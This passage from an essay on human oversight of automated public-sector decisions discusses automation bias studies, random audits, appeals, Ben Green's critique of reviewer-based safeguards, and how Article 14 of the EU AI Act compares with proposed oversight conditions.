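A limit can also go wrong. A car that brakes for a shadow may cause a crash, so automatic halts have their own f. They suit systems that have a safe state to stop in. Gaube and colleagues also suggest that real-time oversight may be impossible for groups of interacting AI agents, which would need restrictions in place before deployment.

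**Deciding first.** In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos asked 199 people to choose healthier ingredients for meals with the help of a simulated AI that was sometimes wrong. Some had to decide before they saw its suggestion, some had to wait for it, and others had to click to see it. These groups accepted fewer wrong suggestions than people who saw the suggestion and an explanation straight away. They still accepted many, and they tended to dislike the designs that worked best. An experiment on meals is modest evidence about how people review benefit fraud cases. Deciding first also takes longer, but it lets an agency count how often reviewers abandon a right answer after seeing the software's suggestion.

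Random audits can catch widespread faults but can miss rare ones. If an agency re-decides 200 randomly chosen cases a month and the usual error rate is 2%, it will find about four errors. If a fault raises the rate to 10%, it will find about 20. An alarm set at 10 errors would catch that fault in more than 99% of the months it was present, with false alarms in fewer than 1% of normal months. But a fault that harmed one claimant in 1,000 would appear in the sample only about once every five months, so the agency also has to watch for unusual totals, such as a sudden rise in refusals for people with one diagnosis.

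American states audit their decisions on unemployment claims every year but still wrongly refuse many, so finding errors is not enough to remove them. Audits seem to work better when someone faces consequences. In a trial in more than 600 Indonesian villages, Olken (2007) found that raising the chance of a government audit from 4% to 100% cut missing money in road projects by about eight percentage points. It is not yet known whether audits have a similar effect on an agency's software.

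**Power and time.** Poland's job centres used software to sort unemployed people into three groups, which determined the help they could get. Clerks could change the result but did so in fewer than one case in 100, according to Niklas (2019) in an article for the research group AlgorithmWatch. Clerks lacked time and feared trouble with their supervisors, though some also thought the software was objective. The low override rate doesn't show how many results were wrong. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends that overriding a result should not harm a reviewer's career, which would rule out productivity targets that count every override as lost time. Each agency would have to test how much time a reviewer needs for a given kind of case.

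### Appeal and delay

Most of the conditions so far help a reviewer spot an error. Notice and appeal involve the person affected by the decision, who knows most about the case. Under *Goldberg v. Kelly*, a 1970 US Supreme Court ruling, a state must offer welfare recipients a hearing before it ends their payments. A wrongly accused recipient who asks for a hearing can keep receiving payments until it takes place.

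Appeals help only the people who file them. If an agency wrongly stops payments to 1,000 people and 18% appeal in time, the appeal rate for nursing-home denials, continuing payments during appeals protects 180 of them. What happens to the other 820 depends on how the agency treats people who don't respond. Michigan's system treated a failure to respond as an admission of fraud. Sending unanswered cases to a caseworker instead would protect people who had moved or never opened the letter.

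This protection costs money. Suppose the agency stops 300 people's monthly payments of €600, and 60 of the stops are wrong. Waiting a month in every case means paying €144,000 to the 240 people who are not entitled to it, or €2,400 for each person spared a wrongful stop. The cost is lower if the agency can recover the money later or check the 300 files faster.

Courts are a poor substitute for an early appeal because many people can't afford to sue. Hoffmann recommends that organisations using AI run their own complaint procedures, with a person reviewing the decision. That person needs access to new facts. South Africa's grant tribunal could not accept new evidence, so it could hardly find errors that came from old data.

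Delaying an action can also reduce harm without an appeal, if the action can wait. For example, a platform can suspend an account before erasing its messages. PocketOS's recovery of its database is convincing evidence that this can work, but it doesn't show how much harm a standard delay would prevent. A delay does nothing if nobody learns of the action before it becomes final, and it would defeat the purpose of an earthquake alert.

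### Green's case against relying on reviewers

Ben Green, a professor at the University of Michigan, argues that oversight rules can also cause harm. Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) surveys 41 policies and finds two flaws. The first is that people are generally unable to supervise algorithms in the way the policies expect. The second follows from the first. If the law treats a reviewer as a safeguard, an agency can adopt a faulty or controversial system without justifying its use, by pointing to the official who has the final say. The agency and its supplier can then avoid responsibility for the harm.

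Green and Chen (2019) asked people to predict how defendants would behave before trial. Participants who saw a risk score still made worse predictions than the score alone. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, the score also widened the racial gap in their decisions in some conditions. The Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025) also reports Green's view that overseers have many cases to review on a tight schedule.

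Green would put the main burden on institutions. Before using an algorithm, an agency would have to show that one is appropriate for the decision and give evidence that the proposed human oversight works. The public would then review this justification, and the agency could go ahead only with democratic approval. Arkansas would have struggled to pass the first stage because it had not projected how deeply its formula would cut home care.

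Sterz and colleagues accept much of this but consider the evidence mixed, because operators have caught automated systems' errors in some studies. In their view, a person can oversee a system effectively under four conditions:

- they can change what happens;
- they know enough about the situation;
- they have control over their own actions, which a job too dull for anyone to stay attentive may take away;
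- they want to reduce the risk.

Someone whose stop button is broken, or whose objections the organisation ignores by default, fails the first condition however hard they try.

*Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) warns of the "MABA-MABA trap", named after old lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at". Policymakers fall into it when they add a person to do what an algorithm does badly, without asking whether the combination will work. The paper proposes regulating the whole system of person and machine, including what the person is there for. Someone who explains refusals to applicants needs different skills from someone who has to spot wrong ones, and may be worth employing even if they never change a decision.

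The pre-launch approval Green proposes also can't catch faults that appear later, like the one in Allegheny County, where staff compensated for some of the wrong scores. Political approval doesn't always prevent harm either, since Robodebt was an elected government's budget measure.

These replies mostly weaken Green's first claim. The Allegheny staff show that people can sometimes do the job, but an agency that has never measured its reviewers' d and f doesn't know whether its own staff can, and a rule that merely requires a reviewer doesn't require it to find out. Green's demand for evidence in advance is also fairly easy to start meeting, with a few hundred files with known answers. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) adds a reason to put this duty on the organisation. Many failures of oversight result from design choices that the reviewer can't control, so laws that blame the reviewer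 may create scapegoats without making anybody safer.

### What Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires

Article 14 of the AI Act is the EU's main rule on human oversight of AI. It covers "high-risk" systems, which include many used in hiring, credit scoring, education and public benefits. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, developers must design these systems so that people can effectively oversee them in use. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output, override it, and halt the system safely. Article 26 requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

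*Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) points out that Article 14 requires a person to be able to override the system, but does not require one to be present. An agency could therefore comply without having someone approve every decision, although Article 22 of the GDPR might still require more.

Article 14 does not apply yet, because the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the high-risk rules in July:

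| System | When Article 14 applies |
|---|---|
| New systems for uses such as hiring, credit and benefits | 2 December 2027 |
| New systems in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |
| Older systems intended for public authorities | By 2 August 2030, or earlier if their design changes significantly |
| Other older systems | Only if their design changes significantly |

A private employer that installs a screening tool in 2026 and never significantly changes its design may never have to comply. Until the rules apply, *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* argues, only contracts between suppliers and customers can settle whether a human fallback is real. The same regulation weakened the Act's training rule. Organisations used to have to ensure that their staff understood AI well enough, but now they only have to take measures to support that understanding.

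### How Article 14 compares with the conditions

Article 14 covers some of the conditions well and leaves others out:

| Condition | What Article 14 requires | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Facts the software lacks | Ability to understand the system and its output | Access to facts from outside the system |
| Targeted review | Oversight that fits the risk, autonomy and context | A rule for irreversible decisions |
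| Automatic halts | A stop button or similar procedure | Limits that work when nobody presses it |
| Deciding first | Awareness of automation bias | Any rule on the order of steps |
| Audits and totals | Ability to detect anomalies | Random re-checking of decisions |
| Power and time | Ability to disregard, override or reverse the output | A minimum amount of time |
| Notice and appeal | Nothing | A hearing before enforcement |
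| Delay | Nothing | Time to undo the action |

Other legal provisions fill some of these gaps. For example, another part of the Act gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions and requires developers to monitor their systems after sale, but neither measure delays a wrongful decision.

Gaube and colleagues' framework helps explain the pattern by dividing oversight into three layers. In the real-time layer, someone corrects individual outputs. In the systemic layer, someone studies results over weeks and retrains or redesigns the system. In the compliance layer, someone enforces the rules. Article 14 deals mostly with the real-time layer, where a reviewer sees one file at a time. Arkansas's nurses noticed that patients with cerebral palsy were losing care, but they needed a way to report this to someone who could change the formula. The framework would have required the state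 to name that person.

The framework also judges oversight by whether harm becomes less likely and less severe. Under Article 14, oversight "shall aim" to reduce risks, which is an easier standard to meet. Gaube and colleagues provide a template for recording who monitors a system, what they can see and how they intervene. When they tried it on a hiring system with two overseers, they found a risk that each would leave the job to the other. They tested the template's usefulness but have not shown that organisations using it do less harm.

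The AI Act's duty concerning automation bias may achieve little. Laux and Ruschemeier argue in *Automation bias in the AI Act* that the Act puts too much of the responsibility on developers and neglects the design and working conditions that cause the bias. For example, a developer can warn a bank's staff not to trust its software too much, but the bank decides how many files they must finish each day.

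Article 14 of the EU AI Act sets its strictest oversight rule for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features. Nobody may act on a match until two competent people have separately confirmed it. The second check probably adds less protection than it seems to, because a lookalike who fools one person could also fool the other. EU or national law can waive the requirement for policing, migration and border control, where a false match can lead to arrest or deportation.

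It is unclear how strictly authorities will test any of this. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes tests ranging from simple checklists to expensive studies of whether oversight works. A caseworker with a training certificate and a stop button would probably pass a checklist, even with only 63 seconds for each file.
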